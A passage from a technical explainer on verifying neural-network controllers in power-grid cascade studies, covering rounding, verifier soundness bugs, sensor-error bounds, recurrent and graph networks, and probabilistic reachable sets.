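A vendor may also compress a network to fit small hardware by storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes the function the network computes, so the tool should analyze the compressed version. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, as a possible way to get guarantees for the installed program, because the rounding errors of this arithmetic have known limits.

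Another option is to verify the program code directly, with rounding included. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. In its most successful configuration, CBMC gave 375 correct verdicts and 69 wrong ones, and was inconclusive on the other 468 tasks. None of the other tools reached a verdict on more than a quarter of the tasks. A false proof is the most serious error for a behavior envelope, and only PeSCo produced any, between 10 and 27 depending on the configuration.

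### Bugs in the verifier

VNN-COMP's ordinary questions do not always reveal a bug that makes a verifier report false proofs. According to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the tool Marabou reported proofs for every question about a set of vision transformers in the 2023 competition, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built test questions with known answers. They trained 26 networks to give wrong outputs at chosen inputs and correct outputs nearby, so that the usual searches would miss the errors. They discarded any planted error that a stronger search could find, which left 206. A tool that reports a proof of correctness for one of these questions must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues included questions of this type in the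 2025 competition.

The competition also discourages guessing. In 2026, a tool lost 150 points for a wrong verdict and earned 10 for a correct one. Rounding makes it harder to decide which verdicts are wrong. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026, so a counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it meets the exact conditions when the organizers run the network in a fixed software environment. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results in another environment.

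Besides using a second verifier, an engineer can run the installed controller on many readings from the region and check whether its outputs stay within the envelope. This takes little effort and tests the hardware and the verifier together. Any output outside the envelope means that something is wrong.

### Errors in the plant model and the sensors

Model error and measurement error enter the calculation as unknown quantities with known limits. Lin and colleagues write the state estimate that a controller receives as the true state plus an error. This covers any sensor or estimation fault if the error's limits are wide enough.

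Suppose the sensor in the frequency example is wrong by up to σ. The battery then responds to the reading instead of the true deviation, so its output shifts by up to |K|σ, where K is the slope of the affine bound. The earlier formula for the width, in which d limits the plant disturbance, gains one term:

w⁺ = ρw + 2|b|e + 2|bK|σ + 2d.

The example has ρ = 0.4, b = 1, K = −0.5 and e = 0.03.

| Errors included | Width added per period | Long-run width |
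|---|---|---|
| Looseness of the controller's bound, ±0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Bound and sensor error of ±0.02 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Bound, sensor error and plant disturbance of ±0.03 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The controller's bound must also hold over a larger region, because the readings can range from −0.52 to 0.52 when the deviation stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

Representing an error in the form it really takes can give a tighter bound. Suppose the plant factor of 0.9 could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95. For deviations of up to 0.5, a modeler could treat this as a disturbance of ±0.025, which raises the long-run width from 0.10 to 0.18. But the effect of a wrong factor shrinks with the deviation, so a tool that treats the factor itself as uncertain gives a long-run width of only 0.11.

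Some simplifications are unsafe. One ARCH benchmark adds a small bounded error to a vehicle's acceleration, and JuliaReach models that error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes over time. A changing error can cause larger deviations. For example, if the battery overcorrects with u = −1.7x, each deviation is −0.8 times the previous one without a disturbance. Starting from zero, a constant disturbance of size s never pushes the deviation past s, but one that changes sign every period can push it almost to 5s.

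The guarantee no longer applies if an error exceeds the limit assumed in the proof. Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that follows the center of a runway using a network's estimates of its position and heading. They set the error limits from tests on simulated camera images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limits cover 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but at 99.7 percent the worst-case errors could take it off the runway. The result therefore depended on a few extreme errors in the test data, and images from a real runway might produce larger ones. Other settings of the same controller remained safe at 99.7 percent.

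The harm from a wrong limit depends on the control loop. The analysis shows that with a sensor error of ±0.02, the deviation eventually stays within about 0.067. If the true error were ±0.1, the deviation could reach 0.13. A single bad reading does less harm because its effect fades. An error of 0.5 in one reading shifts the next deviation by 0.25, but three periods later the shift has shrunk to 0.016. Near a trip limit, however, even a brief excursion might disconnect a line.

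Random testing can miss these worst cases. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover with uncertain position estimates, running 10,000 trials with random errors from each starting state. The trials missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision, probably because random errors seldom all push in the same direction.

The error limit can also change over time. The rover's position estimate gets worse while its headlights are off and improves when they come on. Lin and colleagues computed how long it could safely drive in the dark from each state. The same calculation could show how long a battery controller can safely run on old data after losing its communication link.

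Software can also test the assumptions during operation by comparing each new reading with the set computed from the previous one. If the reading lies outside that set, even after allowing for sensor error, at least one assumption has failed, and the cascade model should go back to using the battery's physical limits.

### Controllers with memory

Recurrent networks carry a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes earlier readings, from one step to the next, so the same reading can lead to different outputs. Suppose a battery controller stores a value m, replaces it at each step with the average of m and the new reading x, and then sets u = −0.5m. If the old value of m can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the output is −0.25x ± 0.125. All of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the old value, and it is about four times the ±0.03 of the earlier affine bound.

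A reachability tool can avoid this by treating the hidden state as part of the plant's state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* does this for two carts connected by springs. The controller has eight memory units, and a second recurrent network with four units models the carts. The method computed exact reachable sets up to the fifth time step, when nine ReLUs could each be on or off.

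That result doesn't transfer directly to a battery in service. The sets are exact for the network that imitates the carts, so a guarantee for the carts would also need a bound on the imitation error. The calculation also starts with an empty memory, but a battery controller may have been running for months when a cascade begins. The method extends to other starting memories, though someone would have to determine which ones are possible.

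*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) identifies this as a central difficulty. A box around the hidden state includes combinations of values that no sequence of readings could produce, and these can cause false alarms. Describing the possible combinations exactly is intractable in general. If a controller only needs the last few readings, an engineer could avoid the problem by using an ordinary network that takes those readings as inputs.

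Transformers are even harder to bound. Marzari and colleagues explain that attention calculations don't fit the piecewise-linear methods that work for ReLUs, and that the length of the history a transformer uses can vary.

### Graph networks and interacting agents

Graph networks, such as those de Jong and colleagues trained to reconnect substation equipment, pass information along the grid's lines. None of the tools that Marzari and colleagues compare lists graph networks as supported. But as long as the grid stays the same, a graph network is a fixed sequence of sums and simple nonlinear functions, so a general tool such as α,β-CROWN should be able to bound it.

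When a line trips, the connections change and the network computes a different function, so a modeler would need a bound for each set of lines in service. A grid with 186 lines has 17,205 possible pairs of outages, and computing a bound for every pair would take just under five hours at one second each. Larger outages have too many combinations to bound in advance, so the tool would have to compute those bounds as the cascade model reaches them.

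For several cooperating learned controllers, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as at least one of them taking an undesired action, so the tool can check each controller separately. They do not say when this is enough to make the controllers safe together, and in a power grid it often won't be. For instance, the three batteries at C on the three-bus grid overcorrected only in combination. Separate bounds are still useful, but the modeler has to combine them with a gain matrix or contracts.

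A controller that keeps learning in service raises a simpler problem, since every update changes the weights and the old bound no longer applies.

### Probabilistic reachable sets

If a sound bound is too loose or takes too long to compute, a modeler can use a probabilistic one. Suppose the modeler draws 299 states at random from the expected operating conditions and runs the controller on each. With 95 percent confidence, at most 1 percent of those conditions produce an output below the lowest one observed. This follows because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The calculation is the same for a network of any size, with or without memory, and it doesn't require the plant's equations. About 3 million draws would reduce the 1 percent to one in a million.

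In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) apply sampling to controllers with memory. They train a classifier to recognize hidden states that could arise in operation, then estimate the share of hidden states that are possible and lead to an undesired action. The user chooses an error tolerance and a confidence level. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a confidence of 99 percent, for example, the estimate has at most a 1 percent chance of being off by more than 0.01.

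That share measures volume, so it may not match how often the action would happen in service. The classifier also learns from histories that occurred during training, few of which may resemble a cascade.

Probabilistic methods can greatly reduce the time needed to map the states in which a controller acts unsafely. Marzari and colleagues compare several methods. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while the probabilistic ε-ProVe covered 90 percent of the unsafe region in 0.65 seconds with an error of 0.02 percent. PREMAP, which had no measured error, covered about the same share in 12.8 seconds. On a task in which an aircraft must rejoin a formation, PREMAP covered 79 percent in 656 seconds, while the probabilistic RF-ProVe covered 90 percent in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3 percent.

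The main weakness for cascade studies is that the guarantee covers only the conditions the samples came from. If the samples came from normal operation, the excluded 1 percent could include every state with several lines out. The chances of error also add up. A cascade with ten controllers and five stages uses 50 bounds, and if each has a 1 percent chance of missing the true output, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 50 percent.

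This kind of guarantee may still be enough for a planner estimating how often blackouts happen. If the chance of a blackout in the cascade model is at most 2 in 1,000, and the chance that any controller leaves its envelope during a run is at most 1 in 10,000, the overall chance of a blackout is at most 2.1 in 1,000. The samples used to establish the 1 in 10,000 bound would have to include conditions during cascades.
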